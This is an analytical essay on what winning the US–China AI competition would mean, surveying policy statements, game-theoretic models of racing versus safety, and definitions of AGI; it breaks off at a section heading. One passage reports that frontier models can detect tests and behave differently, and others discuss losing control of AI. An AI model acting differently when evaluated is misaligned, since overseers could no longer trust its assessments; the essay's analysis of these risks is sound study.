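# What it would mean to win the US–China AI competition

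## Who says the competition must be won, and what they mean by it

Only the United States and China have well-funded companies working at the leading edge of artificial intelligence. Since about 2017, politicians, executives and analysts, most of them American, have described the rivalry between the two countries as a race that one of them will win. They say the outcome will affect things such as economic growth, military superiority and who decides what rules the technology follows. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, President Donald Trump answered that the US was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

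Trump did not explain what winning would mean. In July he had told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that America was already "substantially number one", as IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reported. Taken literally, this means that the winner is whoever is ahead and the contest never ends. His officials have insisted on winning more firmly than they have defined it. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, called the consequences of losing "unthinkable". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called victory "non-negotiable" in a White House (2025) press release, though he added a goal that is at least measurable, that the world should continue to run on American technology.

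Some former policymakers have noticed that the United States hasn't defined what winning means. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, wrote after leaving office that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its technology rivalry with Beijing. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, sees a broad bipartisan consensus that America must compete with China but no agreement on the end state. A government that wants to build a particular AI system before anyone else will spend differently and take different risks from one that wants most of the world's customers. Withholding chips from a rival may help with the first goal and hurt the second.

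### What the two countries are competing over

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model that was on the frontier in 2024 can be unremarkable in 2026. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in its policy paper *2028* (2026) that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones as of May 2026, but warned that such estimates are uncertain.

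Compute is the computing power that developers need to build, or train, a model and then run it for customers. Both jobs take very large numbers of specialised chips, and here the American advantage is much wider. Kahl said in late 2025 that about 75% of the world's high-end AI compute was in the US or belonged to American cloud companies, against about 15% for China. Chips are the bottom layer of what the industry calls the AI stack. Above them are data centres and cloud services, then models, then the applications that ordinary users see. The layers can come from different countries. If a bank in Jakarta runs a Chinese model on American chips, it isn't obvious which country has won the customer.

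A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The leading American labs keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models. The Trump administration favours open-weight models in its main policy document, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), because start-ups can use them without depending on a single supplier and because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, objects that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

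Export controls are US and allied limits on selling advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The Biden administration introduced the broad version in October 2022. Chinese manufacturers can't yet fill the gap. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that puts Huawei's total output of processing power in 2026 at 4% of Nvidia's. But the controls reduce China's access to computing power without ending it. The Chinese company DeepSeek startled Washington in January 2025 with its R1 model, which it had trained on Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had built these chips to reduced specifications so that it could legally sell them in China. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, found that American officials treated the chips as proof that the controls leaked, while Chinese state media treated them as proof that the blockade had failed.

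### From a Chinese plan to an American slogan

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). According to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, with a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan a year, and to make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, with output of 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it was to be the world's "primary AI innovation center". These goals are more specific than most of what followed in Washington, though there is no agreed way to measure a primary innovation centre. The government was also partly catching up with business, since Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the state set any targets (Triolo and Goodrich, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, 2018). Chinese policymakers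 have since put more weight on efficient models and everyday use than on the single most powerful system, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

American defence and technology circles reacted at once. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's history of the race language, begins its account of the American side with a sponsored article published in *The Atlantic* that same year. In it, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS put the contest at least on a par with the space race. Companies soon used the idea to seek public money and argue against restrictions. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up; one official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that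 restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

Altman's "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as able as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, senior Biden officials grew more worried that AGI was close. They feared that the first country to reach it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), in which it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like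 program" to race to AGI and acquire it. MeriTalk reported that this was the top item among 32 recommendations.

Achieving AGI might end the race, but the commissioners described two different levels of capability under that name. They defined AGI as systems as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain, then added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that beats the best human at everything is close to what most writers call superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Such a system might arrive years after one that only matches humans.

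DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's second inauguration in January 2025. The next day Alexandr Wang, head of the defence supplier Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the phrase "Sputnik moment". The new administration kept its predecessor's vocabulary but changed the aim. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a race for "global dominance", predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and compares the effort to the space race. It later adds that America must also have the most powerful systems and lead the world in applying them. The plan therefore sets about five goals without indicating which matters most if the country can't achieve them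 all.

By September 2026 people were citing the race mainly to answer calls for caution. Trump's remark in Ireland came a day after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails, provided America kept its "edge".

The goal of winning is vague enough to support opposite policies. Under Biden it was a reason to keep chips from China, and under Trump it became Sacks's reason for preferring that Chinese AI run on American chips. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) dismisses the race as a convenient fiction for raising money and attracting talent. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which then serve as evidence that there is a race. This is a fair account of how the language spreads,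 and it is supported by the lobbying that Transformer documents, though Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research institutes in its story. But a claim can be true even if people benefit from making it. China did set itself a goal for 2030, and its companies did close much of the gap at the frontier. The critics have shown that calling the competition a race establishes very little, so the sensible next step is to ask what the competition consists of.

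### Two ways of dividing the contest

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, distinguish five races. In the race to innovate, which they identify with AGI, they give the US a narrow and fragile lead. The race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies looks worse for America, because procurement is slow and China has a system for transferring commercial technology to its military. In the race to put AI to work across the economy, American companies excel at software, while China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is pioneering "dark factories" that run day and night without human workers. The race to build the global tech stack is over whose chips, data centres and technical standards other countries adopt. Kahl and Mitre think that American investment follows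 the market to rich countries and leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to Chinese suppliers. Nobody should want to win the fifth, the race to the bottom, in which each side cuts corners on safety to keep up with the other and the chance of a disaster rises for both.

Anthropic published its own division in May 2026, with four fronts:

1. Intelligence: who develops the most capable models.
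2. Domestic adoption: who integrates AI best across business and the public sector.
3. Global distribution: whose AI stack the world economy runs on.
4. Resilience: who stays politically stable through the economic transition.

Both lists include strong models, use at home and supply abroad. Anthropic, Kahl and Mitre agree that having the best model isn't enough to win. They also reject the idea of a finish line. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests one, and Kahl calls competition "more verb than outcome". Some of the remaining differences are only in how the lists group issues. Kahl and Mitre treat military use as a separate race, while Anthropic treats it as a consequence of having better models and adopting them faster. Anthropic makes political stability a separate front, while Kahl and Mitre include mass unemployment in the economic race.

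Safety is a more serious difference. Kahl and Mitre think the danger comes from competing in a hurry, and they propose, among other things, narrow cooperation with Beijing, starting with sharing information about AI incidents. Anthropic also supports such talks, but expects them to go best when America is far ahead, because companies and governments in a close contest feel more pressure to skip precautions. Anthropic therefore treats a bigger lead as a safety measure. On Kahl and Mitre's account, a bigger lead would less clearly improve safety, because the effort to build it adds to the hurry.

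They also rank the parts differently. Anthropic puts intelligence first because it thinks better models drive both adoption and sales abroad. Kahl and Mitre doubt that reaching the frontier first will be decisive, since capable models soon become widely available, and they expect whoever uses the technology best to win. Which view is right depends mainly on whether customers, generals and factory managers need the best model or only a good one. The two sides may disagree partly because they are picturing different gaps between American and Chinese models. Kahl and Mitre were writing about Chinese models a few months behind, and a cheaper product that close to the frontier can easily be good enough. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and at the present pace, a model two years behind might not be good enough for much. Anthropic concedes, though, that China could make up for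 weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them for less.

Both rankings come from people with interests at stake. Anthropic sells frontier models, so its ranking puts its own product at the top. It asks for tighter chip controls, action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and government help in exporting American AI, all of which would hold back its competitors or enlarge its market. Kahl served in the administration that wrote the chip controls, and credits them with part of America's lead. Mitre works at RAND, in a centre on the geopolitics of AGI. RAND has taken money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, which may make a race to the bottom a more natural item to list. RAND states in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that donors have no influence over its findings.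 These interests don't refute the rankings, but they are a reason to check them against evidence.

### Four questions for any definition

People most often compare the AI race to the space race. President Kennedy's target was to land a man on the Moon and bring him home before the end of the 1960s, and the public could see whether America had done it. Two writers in Lawfare observe that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon. The analyst Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, prefers to talk of winning "the AI future", which is broader and probably wiser but no easier to check. A usable definition of winning requires answers to four questions.

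Kahl reports that people judge the frontier race by the quality of models and the quantity of compute. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues for company revenue and market share instead. China's planners used industrial output. All of these are proxies for what people actually care about, and a proxy can improve when the real goal does not. For example, a country could lead on every benchmark while its hospitals and factories work much as they did before.

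What it means to win depends partly on how large a lead is required, since a lead could be a week or two years. If any lead is enough, the US has already won several of these contests, and it is hard to explain the urgency.

Anthropic names 2028 as the deadline for winning, and China's State Council named 2030. Trump names no date, so no result could show that America had lost or could stop competing.

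*Is one side's gain the other's loss?* A gain in market share for one side must be a loss for the other, but productivity can grow faster in both economies at once, and one may even gain from the other's inventions. The definition of winning therefore decides whether holding China back counts as progress or only as harm to China.

"Whoever wins AI wins" answers none of the four questions. Anthropic's version, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, does much better because it gives a threshold and a date, though someone still has to convert differences between models into months.

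Six definitions recur in the American debate, and each has a public advocate, though most of these people would be glad to win by several of them. Transformer quotes Sacks on supplying the world, Wang on war-fighting, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on standards. The case for productivity is less of a slogan. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the race as a marathon of diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, rather than a sprint to AGI. Any gain in productivity would have to come from that diffusion.

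| Definition of winning | A leading advocate | The goal in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI first | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Race to AGI and acquire it through a national programme |
| Leading on frontier benchmarks | Anthropic | Keep the best models 12 to 24 months ahead |
| Supplying most of the world's AI | David Sacks | Have the world run on the American stack |
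| Holding a military edge | Alexandr Wang | Bring new technology into war-fighting fastest |
| Raising productivity faster | RAND | Spread AI through the economy over the long run |
| Writing the standards | Scott Bessent | Let no country but the US set the global standard |

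## Finish line, lead or share: how the prize sets the risk worth taking

The six goals differ in form as well as in content. Reaching AGI first would be a finish line, a one-time event. Keeping American models 12 to 24 months ahead would be a lead, which has to be maintained for as long as it matters. Supplying most of the world's AI would be a share of a total that several countries divide. The form of the prize affects how much worse it is to lose than to win, and that difference largely determines how much danger a country should accept to win.

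### Three forms of victory

In the textbook patent race, two companies try to invent the same drug. The first to file gets the exclusive right to sell it, and the other gets nothing, even if it was only a week behind. This race has a finish line, so the size of the winner's lead doesn't affect the prize, and neither company has any reason to keep hurrying once the patent office has decided.

If winning means holding a lead, the definition has to include a period as well as a margin. A football club at the top of the league table may lose its lead next week, so the league can name a champion only by choosing a day to stop counting, after which the clubs start again. A club can also extend its lead without playing any better, if its rival loses. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this in a formula where a country's security equals its own AI capability minus the product of its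 rival's capability and a "rivalry coefficient". If the coefficient is 1, only the gap counts, so two countries that advance equally gain no security. If it is above 1, equal advances make both less secure.

When two phone makers split a market 60 to 40, one can gain share only at the other's expense. But the market can grow, and 40% of a market that has doubled is worth more than 60% of the old one. The smaller company also stays in business, unlike the loser of the patent race.

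### Does AI have a finish line?

In September 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that there was "no such thing as winning the race", only constant racing. He suggested that the leading labs may be building something like a car whose top speed rises from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers care about that, but a 100-mile-an-hour car is enough for everyone else. On this view, fewer and fewer customers will need the best model. Those who do will be in cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research, where Furman thinks second best may not work at all. He also expects each country to learn from and copy the other's discoveries.

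The comparison with cars works well for jobs where quality has a ceiling. Once a model transcribes a meeting correctly, a better one adds little. The comparison works less well if more capable models can do new kinds of work, such as running a whole drug-development programme rather than summarising papers. Furman treats this as an open question. His exceptions are also the uses that governments care about most, so a government could accept his whole argument and still want the best model. But having the best model would be a lead, which the government would have to keep paying to maintain.

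The usual candidate for a finish line is a decisive strategic advantage. A country that had one would dominate all its rivals and could stop them from ever catching up, which would end the competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a goal state, which is why nobody speaks of a "GDP race". They think a decisive strategic advantage would qualify and doubt that anything else would. They oppose racing and doubt that AGI would give anyone this much power, but they accept that the case for racing depends on AGI doing so.

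The atomic bomb shows that the same technology can be a finish line in one conflict and a lead in another. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, argues that the order in which countries got the bomb mattered in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. He finds it less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. Axios adds that Germany surrendered before America had used the bomb, and that decades of expensive stalemate with the Soviet Union followed. America had the bomb to itself for a few years but didn't use that time to prevent a Soviet one. A country that reaches AGI six months early will likewise have crossed a finish line only if it is able and willing to use those months to stop the other country.

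### How much risk each prize justifies

Suppose two countries each have a 50% chance of winning if both develop AI carefully, but one could raise its chance to 70% by hurrying. Even careful development carries a 2% chance of a disaster, which would mean a loss of 100 (in arbitrary units) for both countries and no benefit from winning. A country's risk tolerance is the highest chance of disaster at which hurrying is still worthwhile.

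The first case is the patent race, where winning is worth 100, losing is worth 0 and disaster is worth −100. The careful path has a 2% chance of disaster and otherwise an expected payoff of 50, so it is worth 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 100, or 47. Hurrying has a probability *d* of disaster and otherwise an expected payoff of 70, so it is worth 70(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, or 70 − 170*d*. The two paths are equally good when *d* is about 13.5%.

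If the winner would dominate the world, losing might be worth minus 100. If the prize is a share, winning might be worth 60 and losing 40. The same calculation of how much risk is worth taking gives very different answers in these two cases.

| Prize | Winning | Losing | Value of careful path | Value of hurrying | Highest acceptable disaster chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World domination | 100 | −100 | −2 | 40 − 140*d* | 30% |
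| Patent race | 100 | 0 | 47 | 70 − 170*d* | 13.5% |
| Market share | 60 | 40 | 47 | 54 − 154*d* | 4.5% |

Most of the difference comes from the gap between winning and losing. Raising the chance of winning by 20 percentage points is worth a fifth of that gap, or 40 units for domination, 20 for the patent and 4 for the market. The patent and the market are worth the same to the two countries combined, but risk tolerance is two-thirds lower for the market only because the loser keeps 40 units.

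So anyone who argues for taking large risks to win has to believe that losing would be terrible. Minus 100 may be too low a value for losing, because it makes defeat by a rival exactly as bad as the disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) objects that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. If losing is worth minus 50, risk tolerance drops from 30% to 21%.

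No single pair of numbers fits a lead, because its value depends on how long it lasts and what the leader does with it. If a lead lasts a year and is then open to challenge, the stakes in any one year may be as modest as in the market. But a country that hurries every year takes the risk every year, and a 4.5% annual chance of disaster adds up to about 60% over 20 years. A disaster would also end the country's chance of winning in later years, which the one-off calculation leaves out. In a contest without an end, a country should therefore accept less risk each year than the table suggests.

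### When the rival hurries too

If the other country hurries too, each is back to a 50% chance of winning. Suppose that hurrying carries a 10% chance of disaster, whether one country hurries or both do. The figures below are what a country can expect in each situation.

| Prize | Both careful | It hurries alone | Only the rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World domination | −2 | 26 | −46 | −10 |
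| Patent race | 47 | 53 | 17 | 35 |
| Market share | 47 | 38.6 | 31.4 | 35 |

If both countries hurry, they end up worse off than if neither had, whatever the prize, because they have given up safety for advantages that cancel out. When the prize is domination or the patent, each country still does better by hurrying regardless of what the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the prize is a share, a country wants to hurry only if its rival does. This is a coordination game, sometimes called a stag hunt, and mutual caution is stable in it as long as each side trusts the other to be careful.

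RAND's model of the race to AGI has the same dividing line. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the increase in a country's chance of winning from haste, multiplied by the difference in value between coming first and second, exceeds the shared expected harm from haste. Here the increase is 0.2 and the expected harm from disaster is about 10. The product is 40 for domination, 20 for the patent and 4 for the market, so only the first two produce a dilemma. RAND also tried a version in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn money from ordinary AI until it does. In that version, caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to come soon and careful development earns more than haste in the meantime.

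These results depend heavily on the assumption that the second country adds no risk by hurrying too. If it does add risk, a country competing for market share would join a hurrying rival only if that raised the total risk from 10% to no more than about 12%. The limit would be 22% for a country competing for the patent and 46% for one competing for domination.

### What the formal models add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, and later researchers have mostly built on its model. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins outright. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, everyone suffers the resulting disaster.

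A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, as in the domination example above. On this scale, enmity is 0.5 in the patent race and 0.125 in the 60–40 market.

When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the trade-off is simple. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning, and the extra chance is worth more the higher its enmity. But it also makes disaster likelier in the cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when safety equals the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams (or at full safety, if that figure is above 1). Greater enmity and more teams both make the race more dangerous. A higher maximum makes it safer, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. Putting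 numbers into the formulas for all three states of knowledge gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.125 | 1 | 0% | 41% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

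The percentages come from an invented scale, so only the comparisons between them are meaningful. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to make up for it, and a leader cuts corners when it can see a rival close behind. Extra teams usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, a weak and reckless team is less likely to win against many rivals.

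In this model the smallest advantage guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that better performance only raises the chance of winning, and they call the strength of this effect decisiveness. Races are generally more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because a small sacrifice of safety can then determine who wins. Openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is low, because states that learn they are far behind stop competing. But openness can be more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is high, because states that learn they are evenly matched compete harder.

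Their historical cases fit loosely. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed America was far behind, and the country built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and America later spent heavily and went ahead with the first test despite an earlier fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. But America had also entered the war in December 1941, so rising enmity would explain it just as well.

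These models bear on Anthropic's claim that a larger American lead would be safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before they have learned to control the risks, supports the claim for moderate rivals, because the country that is behind doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap reduces the risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high. A larger lead may therefore make the world safer only if the country behind doesn't regard defeat as a catastrophe.

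### Does a bigger disaster deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that once a race is under way, the threat of disaster won't stop it, however bad the disaster would be. If one country's AI fails, the other suffers equally, so a country faces the same loss whether it leads or follows, and the loss cancels out when it compares the two. Suppose an AI is worth 10, costs 1 to deploy and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each country loses 100. The country that deploys it expects to lose 13, while a country that lets its rival deploy the same AI expects to lose 20. Each would rather go first, even though both would prefer that nobody did. Tan calls such cases the "suicide region", which grows as the disaster gets worse.

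Sharing the prize shrinks this region. If the follower receives 40% of the benefits, an AI has to be five times as valuable before it is worth rushing to deploy, and at an even split there is no reason to rush. This is the strongest argument in the literature for treating AI as a share where possible. But the size of the disaster cancels out only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If a country's restraint makes its rival more likely to hold back, waiting reduces the danger, and the size of the disaster matters again.

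*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause, which is assumed to be perfectly safe. If the states are level, the winner takes everything, and the outcome is fairly predictable, then by the paper's formulas a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A state would pause while its rival races only if catastrophe were about 8.9 times as bad. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the figures fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Between the two thresholds, a state has reason to pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too.

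Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more realistic because governments increasingly fear losing control. Their evidence is open letters, opinion polls, summits and the founding of safety institutes. These show concern but don't measure how a government weighs catastrophe against victory. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

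All of these models assume a finish line or something close to it. The main exception is *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which two firms can keep improving their AI forever. Each earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, though both gain if they advance together. Safety knowledge grows at its own steady pace, and disaster is possible whenever the best AI is ahead of it. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing isn't stable, and they can keep to the pace of safety research without any agreement. In between, either pattern can persist. Both firms would be better off going slowly, but in one worked case a leader that slows down alone earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing. This middle range is wider when a rival's progress hurts more.

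Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a model can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages haste. Firms that can watch each other for years can each respond by racing if the other abandons restraint, and that threat deters them both. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies and say only that they think their results might apply to the US and China.

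### What the models leave out

Most of the models represent a country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer quick results to the country's long-term interest. RAND notes that its model combines the benefits of inventing AGI with those of adopting it, although America may be concentrating on invention and China on adoption. This makes the models a poor guide to contests over productivity or market share.

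They also tend to set the size of the prize and the size of the danger separately. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the two are connected, because if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the AI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes makes the contest between America and China less stable, but that accumulating risks to both countries could give them a reason to cooperate.

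The most important omission is disagreement about how likely disaster is. RAND assumes that both countries see the same risks. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact and leave beliefs about it to future work. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, but not in how likely they think it is. Even the people building the technology give widely different estimates. According to the essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

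Differences of this size can determine whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma. The essay compares racing with a complete halt, in which nobody wins or loses. On that comparison, racing stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster reaches 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Two people who agree about the prize can therefore disagree about whether a treaty could hold, purely because one expects a 5% risk and the other 20%.

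The less worried country may also push the other into hurrying. In the patent race, where risk tolerance was 13.5%, if one government puts the risk of hurrying at 5% and the other at 20%, the first hurries. The second thinks this is reckless, but by its own estimate its expected payoff is now 4 if it stays careful and 20 if it hurries too, so it also hurries. Each government has a further reason to go first if it thinks the other's AI is more dangerous than its own, an incentive Tan calls a "saviour premium". If each believes that its own AI has a 10% chance of causing the disaster and its rival's has a 20% chance, this incentive is worth 10 units when the disaster would mean a loss of 100 units, and it grows with how bad they think the disaster would be.

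## Winning as reaching AGI first

A country wins by this definition if one of its developers builds AGI, and keeps control of it, before any developer in the rival country does. The competition ends when that happens, so the definition needs no deadline. But people use "AGI" for at least three levels of ability, and how much the winner gains depends on which level the definition uses.

### Where the finish line might be

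The lowest candidate threshold for AGI is AI that only matches skilled humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set the threshold a little higher, requiring a system to match the most competent humans in every field and be able to pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. A country with AI like this could automate a great deal of work, but it wouldn't necessarily gain more than a country that built it six months later. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the advantage might go to the state that spreads AGI through its economy, which may not be the state that invented it.

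Some people use "AGI" to mean AI that can take over the work of AI researchers. Such a system could help build a better one, which would do the research better still. Writers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement or, if it runs very fast, an intelligence explosion. The system might still do other work, such as law, poorly, so it could arrive before AGI in the ordinary sense. A small lead in building it could matter a lot, because the feedback loop might widen that lead.

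Others mean superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman write about this level because it offers the clearest case for a decisive military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that countries could race for any AI powerful enough to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, whatever its other abilities. This target is worth reaching by definition, but nobody can say in advance how capable the AI would have to be.

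### Would anyone know?

American companies may already have built AGI by its least demanding definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2026 *Nature* article in which Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues say there is clear evidence that AI has human-level intelligence. Two other researchers declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, but that was a minority view. In a survey that year, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, though estimated arrival dates have since moved much earlier.

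If Chen and colleagues are right, the race to human-level AI is over, yet the United States hasn't gained the power to dominate China, and Chinese developers have carried on. So either the systems of 2026 fall short of AGI, or reaching AGI in this sense doesn't decide the competition.

Automated research is harder to date because it comes by degrees, and there may never be a particular day on which it has clearly begun. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. He said recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry.

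Tests won't settle the matter either. Rendall and colleagues observe that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, and that existing assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. Frontier models can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A company could also keep its winning system secret. Katzke and Futerman think a rival would notice a very large project from its energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers, but those signs wouldn't show whether the project's latest model had reached AGI.

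Superintelligence would probably become obvious only after its owner had used it, which would be too late for the loser. Governments would therefore have to act on guesses. A government might believe it was about to lose when its rival was nowhere near superintelligence, and that false belief could be as dangerous as a correct one.

### The case for racing

By racing, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mean letting the wish to reach AGI before others drive a country's AI policy. A racing government avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. They find that the case for doing so usually rests on four premises:

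1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A country that controls AGI while its competitors don't has a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or is likely to start.

The claim about feasibility has grown stronger since they wrote in 2025. In January 2026, Amodei thought developers would very likely build what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within the next several years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The acceleration he described in September makes that easier to believe. The experts who predicted 2047 answered before AI wrote most of the leading companies' code. In any case, a government can think it should prepare for AGI without being sure that AGI is close.

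The boldest prediction of what AGI would bring comes from *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that those who had it would completely dominate those who didn't. The reasoning is that AGI could automate most or all labour, that huge numbers of AI workers would speed up science and industry, and that a country far ahead in both could turn its lead into military power. For example, its AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defence, so that the enemy could no longer threaten nuclear retaliation.

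Aschenbrenner believed the survival of the free world was at stake. Those who share his fear can point to Anthropic's claim that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments and companies. With a decisive advantage, the party might make that kind of rule permanent and extend it abroad.

The last premise, that China is racing too, has the least support. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of it in Beijing's public statements or actions. But if the United States acts on this premise, it could cause China to start racing.

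### Amodei on a Chinese lead

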